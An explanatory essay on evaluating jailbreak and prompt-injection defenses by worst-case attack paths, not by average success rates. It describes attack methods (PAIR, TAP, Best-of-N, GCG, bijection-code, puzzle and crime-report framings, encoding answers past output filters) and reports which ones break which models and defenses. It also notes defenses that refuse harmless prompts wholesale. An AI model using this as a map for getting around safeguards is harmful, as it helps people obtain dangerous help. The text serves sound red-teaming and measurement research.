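# Measuring AI Defenses by the Attack Paths They Leave Open, Not by Average Success Rates

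## What is an attack success rate, and what does it leave out?

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with malware or chemical weapons. Many also run filters that look for harmful material in the models' inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Prompt injection is a related attack on AI agents, which read email, browse the web and run code for their users. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent acts for the attacker.

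Developers and outside researchers test a model's defenses by attacking it themselves, which is called red teaming, and report an attack success rate (ASR). Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe ASR as the dominant metric in the field and define it as the fraction of harmful prompts for which an attack elicits a harmful response. Because ASR is an average, it describes how a model fares against a typical attack on a typical request, but someone who wants help with a weapon cares whether any attack will get it.

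### The parts of a test

A test starts with a set of requests, each stating one harmful goal before any attack changes the wording. A request might ask for help building a phishing website, for example. Many studies take their requests from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), which has 510, 400 in text and 110 with images. The requests cover seven areas of harm, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and copyright violation. *HarmBench* also provides a fixed testing procedure and a classifier that scores the responses.

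The attack then rewrites the request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the attack as a function that takes the plain request and returns a new prompt, for instance by adding a suffix or encoding the words. A technique is a general way of building an attack, such as role-play. A variant is a specific version of a technique, such as role-play with a particular script and a set number of rewriting rounds. An attempt is one query to the model and the response it returns. A technique can have many variants. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 variants of one encoding attack.

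The target is the model together with its defenses. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish model-level defenses, such as refusal training, which change the model itself, from system-level defenses, such as input and output filters, which are added around the model. Commercial services often combine the two. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, offline monitoring, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests or responses during the conversation. A prompt that gets past the refusal training may still fail at the output filter, so a success rate measured on the model alone does not apply to a product that adds filters. The HarmBench comparison of 33 models concentrated on model-level defenses. A jailbroken model can also get past an output filter by writing its answer in an encoding that the filter fails to recognize.

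Finally, a judge, which can be a person, a classifier or a language model, labels each response as a success or a failure for the attack. HarmBench's criteria count a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the code it wrote has bugs. This separates the model's willingness from its competence. Judges make mistakes, and these change the measured ASR because the calculation treats every label as correct.

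Write P₁ to Pₙ for the requests, τ for the attack, L for the target and J for the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With one attempt per request,

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)), Pᵢ)

which is the number of successes divided by the number of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name misleads, because the figure usually gives the share of goals that an attacker achieved and not the share of attacks that worked. The formula in Mazeika and colleagues, on the other hand, takes several rewritten prompts for the same request and reports the share of those prompts that succeeded. With a single attempt per request the two readings agree. With more they can come apart completely: if a tester makes five attempts at each of ten requests, and exactly one of the five works every time, the attacks succeeded in 20% of attempts and on 100% of requests.

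### Why one route is enough

The argument that attackers have the easier job, because they need only one bug that the defender has missed while the defender must find them all, is older than language models. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a software product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, the attacker, can spare 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, the defender, has 10 million hours a year. Anderson says Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. The figures in the example actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, so Brian is even more likely to have missed it.

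For a language model, the counterpart of Paddy's bug is an attack path, a variant that works against a given model for at least one request. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) says that a target of prompt injection must resist every technique, because "one technique that works is enough to break it". The attacker can discard any number of failed attempts, although outside the laboratory each one is a chance to get caught.

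Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, rejects the view that a defender's job is to leave no vulnerabilities for anyone to find. Defenses can help without removing a vulnerability. Isolating the parts of a system can force an attacker to chain several flaws together, hashing passwords makes stolen data less valuable, and detection shortens the time an intruder has. So the attacker's advantage is clearest when the goal is a single harmful response, and weaker when the attacker must turn responses into actual harm while someone is watching.

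According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US and UK governments and private organizations spent thousands of hours red teaming the model before its launch, and nobody found a universal jailbreak (one variant that works on most requests in a domain). In June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came after the government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had prompted the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

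Anthropic objected that the route was narrow and that weaker models on the market could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which criticizes how developers grade such reports, also calls it an alleged narrow jailbreak. One path was enough to take a model off the market, and the dispute was over how much that path gave attackers. Anthropic's later draft scale for jailbreak severity scores breadth separately from the capability an attacker gains.

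Nobody seems close to blocking every attack path. Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible", and the UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though finding them now takes more expert time for some models. If some paths will always remain, it matters how many there are and how much an attacker can do with each one, and an average success rate measures neither.

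### Three defenses with the same average

Suppose a tester tries five techniques, with one variant of each, once on each of ten requests. That makes 50 attempts against each defense. Defenses A, B and C each let through ten of the 50, so each has an average ASR of 20%. The cells below list, by number, the requests that each technique breaks.

| Defense | Technique 1 | Technique 2 | Technique 3 | Technique 4 | Technique 5 |
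|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 10 | none | none | none | none |
| B | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| C | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 | 9, 10 |

The same 50 results also yield three other measures. The best-single-technique rate is the highest ASR that any one technique reaches. Union coverage, which Maple and colleagues propose as a standard figure, is the share of requests that at least one variant breaks. Technique coverage, which Damianakis and Psounis report alongside ASR, is the share of techniques on a stated list that succeed at least once.

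| Defense | Average ASR | Best single technique | Union coverage | Technique coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100% | 100% | 1 of 5 |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5 of 5 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 100% | 5 of 5 |

The average is the same for all three defenses. The success rate of the best single technique is highest for A but equal for B and C, although B protects eight of the ten requests against everything in the test and C protects none. Union coverage differs between B and C but is the same for A and C. Technique coverage alone makes A look like the strongest of the three, although a single technique defeats it completely. Identifying all three patterns requires union coverage and either the best single technique's success rate or technique coverage.

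Which defense is worst depends on the attacker. The average is accurate for an attacker who picks a request and a technique at random and tries once, since that attacker succeeds 20% of the time against any of the defenses. An attacker with one fixed goal who tries the five techniques in random order needs three tries on average against A or C, and never more than five. Against B, the same attacker either succeeds on the first try or never succeeds. An attacker who wants all ten answers needs about 12 attempts against A, because the technique that breaks the first request also breaks the other nine. Against C, an attacker who starts the search afresh for each request needs about 30.

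A, B and C also need different repairs. A's developer has one technique to block, B's could filter the subject matter of two requests, and C's has five separate techniques to deal with. Anderson notes that one new compiler might remove a whole class of bugs at once. But in practice a fix may stop one variant of an attack and let similar ones through, so even A's repair could take more than one try.

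Real results fall between these patterns. In one experiment, Maple and colleagues tested the small open model Mistral-7B on 100 HarmBench requests using PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes and revises the prompts. They ran it with three sets of instructions for the attacking model, built around role-play, logical appeal and authority. With a single round of prompting, the three variants succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of the requests. The average is 20%, as in the example, and the best variant did only slightly better. Together they succeeded on 48%. If they had all succeeded on the same requests, the combined rate would have been 24%, and with no overlap it would have been 60%, so Mistral-7B was closer to C than to B.

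A search with a higher success rate can also find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system, in which a search that only exploited what already worked reached an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that only explored reached 40.0% and found 81.

### Where an average can hide a maximum

An average can hide a maximum in three places: across attempts, across techniques and across requests.

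The number of attempts matters because most models sample their answers with some randomness, and a prompt that fails once may work on a later try. The three-defense example allows only one attempt per cell, so it doesn't show the effect of retrying.

An ASR averaged across techniques depends on which techniques the tester included. HarmBench's 2024 comparison used 18 attack methods and ranked the models by average ASR. Every model, including those with the lowest averages, had poor robustness against at least one method. It is harder to account for a technique that is missing from the test. Damianakis and Psounis define a target's robustness as its survival rate against the class of techniques it resists least. If a test covers only some classes, the lowest survival rate it finds will be at or above the true minimum. Leaving out a technique can therefore make a defense look stronger than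 it is, but not weaker.

An average success rate gives every request the same weight, even though requests differ in how easily attacks succeed on them and how much harm follows. Of HarmBench's 400 text requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material. Mazeika and colleagues found relatively low success rates on these, because the classifier counts a response only if it contains the protected text. Success rates were considerably higher on the 100 contextual requests, which supply specific background material and which the researchers included because a search engine would be little help with them. In a combined average, the low rate on song lyrics and book passages offsets the high rate on requests with more potential for harm.

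Quite different spreads of success rates across requests can also produce the same average. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled answers to 100 harmful requests from two Llama 2 chat models at many settings, including different temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed while others went from almost no chance to a small one, and those small chances matter to anyone who can try again.

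One remedy is to publish the separate results that the average combines. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, organizes its jailbreak test as a table of hazard categories by attack types, so a reader can look for the hazard, attack or combination of the two with the worst result.

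## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared only if they measure the same thing, whether they come from splitting one average or from different papers. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that ASRs often don't. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack, under certain conditions, achieves a goal drawn from a certain population of goals.

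They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Measurement validity requires that each ASR estimates its own probability accurately, which means that the requests represent the goals of interest and the judge's labels match the real criteria for harm. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. Higher survival on the new drug wouldn't show that it is better, and enrolling more patients wouldn't help because the two groups would still be measured at different times.

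Chouldechova and colleagues' main case comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who introduced generation exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG, an older attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a string to add to the request. The same judge scored both attacks. But for generation exploitation they sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. For GCG they ran the search for 500 steps and sampled a single response to the final prompt. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time. So the 89% is roughly an ASR at 392 and the 31% is an ASR at 1, and it remains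 unclear which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 strings, taken from the 500 it tried during the search, succeeds.

A rate based on many attempts also needs a baseline with as many attempts. Chu and colleagues, in a large comparison, gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but gave plain requests, sent without a jailbreak, only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a very high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used an ordinary temperature and still found that half of 50 plain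 requests succeeded within 100 attempts, though none succeeded on a single attempt.

Papers also use the same name for different measures. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for union coverage, while the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack uses it for the ASR of the single best variant. For defense C in the earlier example, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 20%.

### Randomness

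*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) describes a jailbreak prompt that worked in 5 of 10 attempts, although the attack that produced it had a published attack success rate of 80%. The 80% is the share of requests for which the attack succeeded, while the 50% is how often one successful prompt worked again. The published rate therefore doesn't measure how dependable the prompts are.

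The three researchers, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, propose counting a prompt as successful only if all k repeats succeed. The more common rule for repeated attempts counts a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a prompt passes the "all of k" rule with probability pᵏ and the "any of N" rule with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With ten attempts the two rules give very different results:

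| Chance of success per attempt | All of 10 succeed | At least one of 10 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 5% | under 0.1% | 40% |

The "all of k" rate measures how dependable an attack is, which matters to someone who wants to sell a prompt or build it into an automated process. As k grows, this rate approaches the share of requests on which the attack never fails. The "any of N" rate measures whether an attack path exists, and as N grows it approaches the share of requests on which the attack has any chance of succeeding.

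Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that published ASRs are systematically inflated. That is fair if the question is how dependably an attack works. But a single-attempt ASR understates the success of an attacker who needs only one harmful answer and can retry. A low "all of k" rate is also poor evidence that a defense is working, because a defense could score close to zero under "all of 10" while letting through a prompt that works half the time.

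Their experiment used four attacks: PAIR; TAP, in which a language model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts; Best-of-N, which retries with random changes to the text; and Crescendo, which works up to the request over several turns. They ran these with five random seeds against five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and used two sizes of the Llama Guard classifier as judges. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks kept the same order, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

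However, when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, the ASR didn't fall as k rose, so the whole decline came from the judge changing its verdicts. This part of the experiment therefore measures the judge's consistency, not how often the prompts fail when repeated. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The main text describes a test set of ten requests, where one changed result in a single run moves the ASR by ten points, but the appendix calculates confidence intervals for 1,000 requests.

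Other work shows that the models vary too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions in models of 7 to 12 billion parameters flipped between random seeds at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single response agreed with the verdict from several samples 92.5% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers from a commercial service, either. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0, and found exact matches 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. (Different wording need not mean a different decision, of course.)

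### Unequal budgets

The comparison between generation exploitation and GCG went wrong because one attack had 392 chances and the other had one. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 published attacks with the same limit on calls to the target model. Every response the target generated counted toward the limit, including refusals and warm-up responses. Three attacks stop after using their fixed set of five or eight templates. The other eight can use up to 100 calls. The table gives results for five of these eight on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, averaged over five target models. The number in parentheses is the attack's rank among the eight.

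| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% (1) | 83.8% (1) | 97.8% (1) | 99.4% (1) |
| TAP | 16.4% (2) | 36.4% (2) | 59.6% (tied 2) | 71.6% (4) |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% (3) | 27.2% (4) | 59.6% (tied 2) | 78.6% (2) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% (6) | 24.4% (6) | 55.0% (4) | 77.2% (3) |
| PAIR | 0.8% (8) | 29.8% (3) | 43.0% (6) | 54.4% (6) |

PAIR revises its prompt using the target's last answer, so it has no feedback to use on the first call. Its success rate rises quickly over the next few calls, then falls behind those of attacks that keep improving. TAP beats Best-of-N at five calls but loses to it at 100, so the two attacks would rank differently in a paper that stopped at five calls and one that stopped at 100, and each ranking would be correct for its own test. ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and nests it in another task, ranks first at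 every budget, so some conclusions hold when the limit changes.

He and colleagues checked the results for two of the target models by resampling the requests 2,000 times. The curves kept their overall shape, but some confidence intervals overlapped at individual budgets. For example, the 1.4-point gap between Best-of-N and Rainbow Teaming at 100 calls is too small to rank them. The intervals also exclude the variation from rerunning the attacks.

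Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger reversal in a smaller experiment, which compared two attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B. One attack rewrites the request repeatedly and could collect up to 25 responses. The other, DeepInception, wraps the request in a fictional scenario and collected one response. The rewriting attack's success rate was 32 points higher, but when each attack could collect at most five responses, it was 50 points lower. For the second comparison, the researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so they can't say how much of the change came from the response limit alone.

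Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can take different amounts of effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) points out that the computing attacks use can differ by orders of magnitude, and proposes comparing them by their total number of arithmetic operations. He et al. object that outsiders can't measure this for closed models, and that attacks using the same amount of computing can make very different numbers of calls, each of which risks a rate limit or a ban. They record the attacker's own computing separately, as calls to the language model that writes the prompts. To break 60% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one call to the target but made about 17 calls per request to the attacking model. PAIR needed a budget of 13 calls to the target but made only about seven per request to the attacking model. An attacker who fears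 losing an account would prefer ReNeLLM, and one who is short of computing power might prefer PAIR. Reporting both numbers is therefore better than merging them, though neither includes the labor of writing templates by hand.

### Test sets and settings

Two attacks with equal budgets can still get different success rates because of the requests used to test them. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) find that common test sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that researchers often use a subset, sometimes as few as 40, without documenting how they chose it. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Two rates near 50%, each from its own sample of 150 requests, would have to differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Beyer and colleagues accept that small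 tests cost less and can be enough when the effect is large.

Testing more requests won't help if a model can comply with them without violating policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that Chu and colleagues had filed under political activities, a category with a reported ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy for one request, be borderline for seven and be plainly acceptable for two. Comparing ASRs between categories of harm is also a problem, because nobody has matched the categories for difficulty. A higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the requests about adult content were milder.

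A model may also be tested with attacks similar to those it was trained to resist. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, which is an attack designed to make the target begin its answer with a set phrase of agreement. R2D2 resists other attacks that aim for the same phrase fairly well, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on the phrase much less. A comparison that used only attacks aimed at that phrase would make R2D2 look more robust than it is.

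ASR can also depend on implementation details that many papers never mention. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests and changed one or two implementation choices at a time, such as the template that formats the conversation, the filter for characters a user couldn't type, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, but it was 47% without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With 100 requests, some of the smaller differences could be noise, but the drop to 47% is too large for that. In a separate test on Llama 2, mishandling one invisible whitespace token lowered the ASR from 91% to 63%.

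The sources disagree about how much the target's temperature matters. Beyer and colleagues criticize the common practice of always taking the model's most probable next word, because real chatbots sample their answers and can produce harmful ones that this method never reveals. Monteuuis and colleagues found that temperature moved the ASR by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, and say researchers need not report it. Both positions fit the Llama 2 results described earlier. Temperature may matter little for a single-attempt rate, but it matters a great deal for "any of N".

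ASR also depends on the attacker's settings. When He and colleagues replaced one small attacking model with another of similar size, the average ASR of the AutoDAN attack on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, while the ASRs of the other six attacks that use such a model changed by about five points or less. The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues scored an attack that translates requests into less common languages at 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another.

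Most published ASRs seem to be roughly right for their own settings, and the problems arise when they are compared across settings. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and ran each under settings as close as possible to the original paper's. The new ASRs were on average 0.26 points higher than the published ones. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points, with extremes of 16 points below and 20 above. The procedure somewhat favored the attacks, because any that fell more than ten points short of the published rate got another round of repairs, while those that exceeded it did not. Still, the typical gap is small compared with the differences that budgets and judges can produce.

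### What to report with a rate

A tester who only wants to show that an attack path exists needs one verified example and no rate at all. Anyone who publishes a rate for others to compare should give:

- the requests, how many there were, how the testers selected them, and whether the target's developer could have trained on them
- the exact version of the target, with its system prompt, filters and temperature
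- the variants of the attack, and any other model it relied on
- the maximum number of calls to the target per request, the rule for stopping early, and the calls to other models
- the counting rule, such as one attempt, any of N, all of k, or the best single variant
- the judge, its temperature, its definition of success, and its error rates on this target and this attack
- a confidence interval, and a note of which sources of variation it covers

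A comparison of two models' ASRs also needs to include how often each model refuses harmless requests, as Beyer and colleagues recommend, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

A report could state a result like this invented one: "Within 20 calls per request, the attack broke 124 of HarmBench's 200 standard requests at least once (62%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 69% for the choice of requests)." A table would then list the settings. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their attack success rate ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code. They add that it is usually impossible to fix a mismatched comparison afterwards without detailed records from the testers. With a log of every attempt, a reader can work out what the rate would have been with five calls instead of 20, or under a different counting rule.

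## How far apart are average and worst-case results for the same model?

A full log also lets a reader summarize one test in several ways. Suppose a tester tries m variants on each of n requests, and write xᵢⱼ = 1 if variant j broke request i and xᵢⱼ = 0 if it didn't. Then

Mean = (1/nm) × Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ

Best = maxⱼ [(1/n) × Σᵢ xᵢⱼ]

Union = (1/n) × Σᵢ [maxⱼ xᵢⱼ]

The mean is the average ASR, the best is the ASR of the most successful variant, and the union is union coverage.

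The mean can't exceed the best, because the mean averages the variants' ASRs and the best is the largest of them. The best can't exceed the union, because every request that the best variant breaks also counts toward the union. The best and the union are equal only when the best variant breaks every request that any other variant breaks. The best describes an attacker who must use one variant for every request, and the union describes one who can choose a different variant for each request.

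Changing the list of variants affects the three summaries differently. Adding a variant that never works lowers the mean but doesn't change the best or the union. Adding one that works can raise the union but never lower it, so a union over 36 variants isn't comparable with a union over three.

### The standard in image research

The union comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker alters an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advised researchers to find the most effective attack for each image before averaging over the images. Otherwise a paper may report that defense A does better against attack X and defense B does better against attack Y, and readers can't tell which defense to use.

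Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built this rule into a test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks and gives the classifier credit for an image only if none succeeds. They ran it on 49 published models trained to resist attack. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

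Taking the union of the attacks contributed little to these drops. In the main results, the four attacks together lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points more than the best one alone, and the difference was less than one point for all but five models. Carlini and colleagues had already noted that the combined and best single-attack figures are often very close in practice. Croce and Hein needed four attacks because no single one was reliable on every model. On one model, an attack left accuracy at 89% while two others reduced it to zero.

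For language models, the success rate of the best single attack can be far below the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. One likely reason is that jailbreaks rewrite a request in very different ways and the models' answers are partly random, so different jailbreaks can succeed on different requests. The four image attacks all search the same small region around an image, so they tend to succeed on the same images.

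### Two attacks with many variants

Maple and colleagues measured the gap for two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 HarmBench requests, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge. For PAIR, they combined the three sets of instructions described earlier with one, two or three rounds of rewriting, which makes nine variants. Bijection learning uses examples in the prompt to teach the model a made-up code, then states the request in that code. They combined six settings for the number of letters the code changes with six for the number of examples, which makes 36 variants and 3,600 attempts per model.

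They also proposed a Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM), which shows how far the best variant stands above the average one:

VSM = (Best − Mean) / Best

The gap between the worst-case and average attack success rates is 0 when all attack variants succeed equally often. With m variants, the gap is at most 1 − 1/m, which it reaches when one variant always succeeds and the others never do.

| Attack and target | Variants | Mean | Best | Union | VSM |
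|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.425 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.312 |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.803 |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.864 |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.842 |

The union is 18 to 33 points above the best variant in every row. On Llama-3.1-8B, no variant of bijection learning broke more than 17 of the 100 requests, but 43 were broken by at least one variant. The unions for PAIR cover only the three variants with three rounds, so a union over all nine could be higher.

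Maple and colleagues want every paper on an attack with adjustable settings to publish each variant's ASR, the VSM and the union. Readers can't calculate the union from the separate ASRs because it depends on which requests succeed under more than one variant. Researchers who tuned an attack before publishing it usually already have the data.

The VSM is harder to interpret than the union because the mean depends heavily on which variants the tester included. PAIR's mean on Mistral-7B includes runs with only one or two rounds, which naturally do worse. When only three-round runs are counted, the three variants average 59%, and the VSM falls from 0.425 to 0.145. Maple and colleagues say that the best result for bijection learning on Mistral-7B overstates typical performance by a factor of five, but their "typical" is an average over 36 variants, 15 of which never worked.

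The best variant in that grid leaves all 26 letters unchanged under the paper's definition of this setting, so the model receives the request in plain text after an example. The six variants with this setting average 66%. The tables give no ASR for plain requests sent without an attack, so some of the 81% may reflect how readily Mistral-7B complies with such requests.

### Would repeating the best variant do as well?

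An attacker who tries three variants has also made three attempts. Maple and colleagues describe PAIR's variants as complementary because they break different requests, but they didn't test whether running the best variant again would also have broken new requests.

Their figures fit either explanation. In the earlier example of one-round PAIR on Mistral-7B, the best variant reached 24% and the union 48%. If the best variant always works or always fails on a given request, running it three times would still succeed on only 24% of requests. If it has the same 24% chance on every request, three independent runs would succeed on 56%. The observed 48% lies between these limits and is almost exactly the 49% expected if each variant's successes fell on requests at random, with no tendency for different variants to suit different requests. With three rounds, the same calculation gives 93%, and the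 observed union is 88%.

Other experiments show that sampling more responses to the same request can by itself greatly raise an attack's success rate. Using a single fixed template, Nguyen and colleagues raised the success rate on Vicuna-7B from 32% to 66% by collecting five responses per request instead of one. This 34-point gain is as large as any gap between best and union in the table, although the test had only 50 requests. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised success rates by up to 37%.

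In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests on Llama-3.1-8B, either sending the same prompt every time or rewording the request for each attempt. They did this with plain requests and with an attack that presents the request as a programming task. The defenses they tested were SAGE, which instructs the model to assess the request before answering, and LlamaGuard-3, a separate classifier that screens the prompt. The table shows how many of the 100 requests succeeded at least once.

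| Prompts sent | No defense | Self-check (SAGE) | Classifier (LlamaGuard-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, same every time | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain request, reworded each time | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Programming task, same every time | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Programming task, reworded each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

For the programming-task attack, rewording added little when the model had no defense or only the self-check. The seven-request gain against the self-check has a 95% interval from −2 to 16, so it could be chance. Against the classifier, rewording added 44 requests, with an interval from 34 to 54. The classifier always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so repeating a blocked prompt is useless, but rewording it gets a new verdict. SAGE has the model judge the request and answer it in one response, so every repeat gives the attacker another chance at a favorable judgment.

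The models in the PAIR and bijection tests had no filter in front of them, so repeating the best variant would probably have closed much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, since rewording plain requests still added 17 with no defense. For a product with an input classifier, a union over different variants is likely to find requests that repetition never would. Zhang and colleagues reworded the requests but kept the same attack, so switching between quite different attacks might help more.

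Testers could settle this for their own results by running the best variant as many times as there are variants and reporting that rate next to the union. This control would still favor repetition slightly, because an attacker doesn't know which variant is best without trying several first. Both figures also depend on a reliable judge. Nguyen and colleagues warn that choosing among many responses can amplify false positives. When Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with operationally useful detail, the number of requests broken under the self-check fell from 67 to 24.

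### Many attacks on one model

The gap between the mean attack success rate and the best attack's success rate is often larger when a test covers unrelated attacks instead of variants of one. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks against ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, with the same harmful requests and the same GPT-4o judge. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest mean success rate, at 9.1%. Half of the attacks never worked on it, and only five reached 20%. But one attack, which hides the request in a puzzle that takes several steps to decode, succeeded 82% of the time. Another, which presents the request as part of a crime report, reached 51%.

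If Fang and colleagues had left out these two attacks, the model's mean would have fallen only from 9% to 5%. A reader would have drawn much the same conclusion from either mean, but the best attack's success rate would have dropped from 82% to 51% or less.

Testing a model against one strong attack can't replace testing it against the whole set, because models have different weaknesses. An attack that mixes two tasks succeeded on 100% of requests against Qwen3-14B and 94% against GPT-5.1, but never against GPT-OSS-120B. Croce and Hein found the same problem with image attacks. The 30 attacks kept the settings from their original papers, so some of the differences between them may come from unequal numbers of attempts.

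Averages can also mislead someone choosing a defense. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 defenses against nine attacks, using 50 harmful requests and an AI agent whose final answers came from Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand. The table shows the undefended agent and five of the defenses.

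| Defense | Mean ASR over nine attacks | Highest ASR | Attacks at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 76% | 1 |
| ICD | 20.2% | 66% | 3 |
| Self Eval | 17.8% | 44% | 3 |
| RPO | 10.0% | 64% | 5 |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 20% | 4 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 0% | 9 |

ICD, which shows the model examples of safe behavior, stopped three of the attacks completely but let through 66% of requests under AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its prompts. Two of those three results are weak evidence for ICD, because one attack never worked on the undefended agent and another worked on only one request in 50. Attacks like these lower every defense's average attack success rate without testing the defense.

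RPO, which adds a protective string to the prompt, has a lower mean attack success rate than Self Eval, which has the model check for harm itself. But AutoDAN succeeded on 64% of requests against RPO and 44% against Self Eval. RPO would be the better choice if attackers spread their attempts evenly over the nine attacks, but Self Eval would be better if they know about AutoDAN. The difference on AutoDAN is only ten requests out of 50, however.

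Prompt Guard let nothing through, but it also refused all 250 harmless prompts in a separate test, so its perfect score is worth little.

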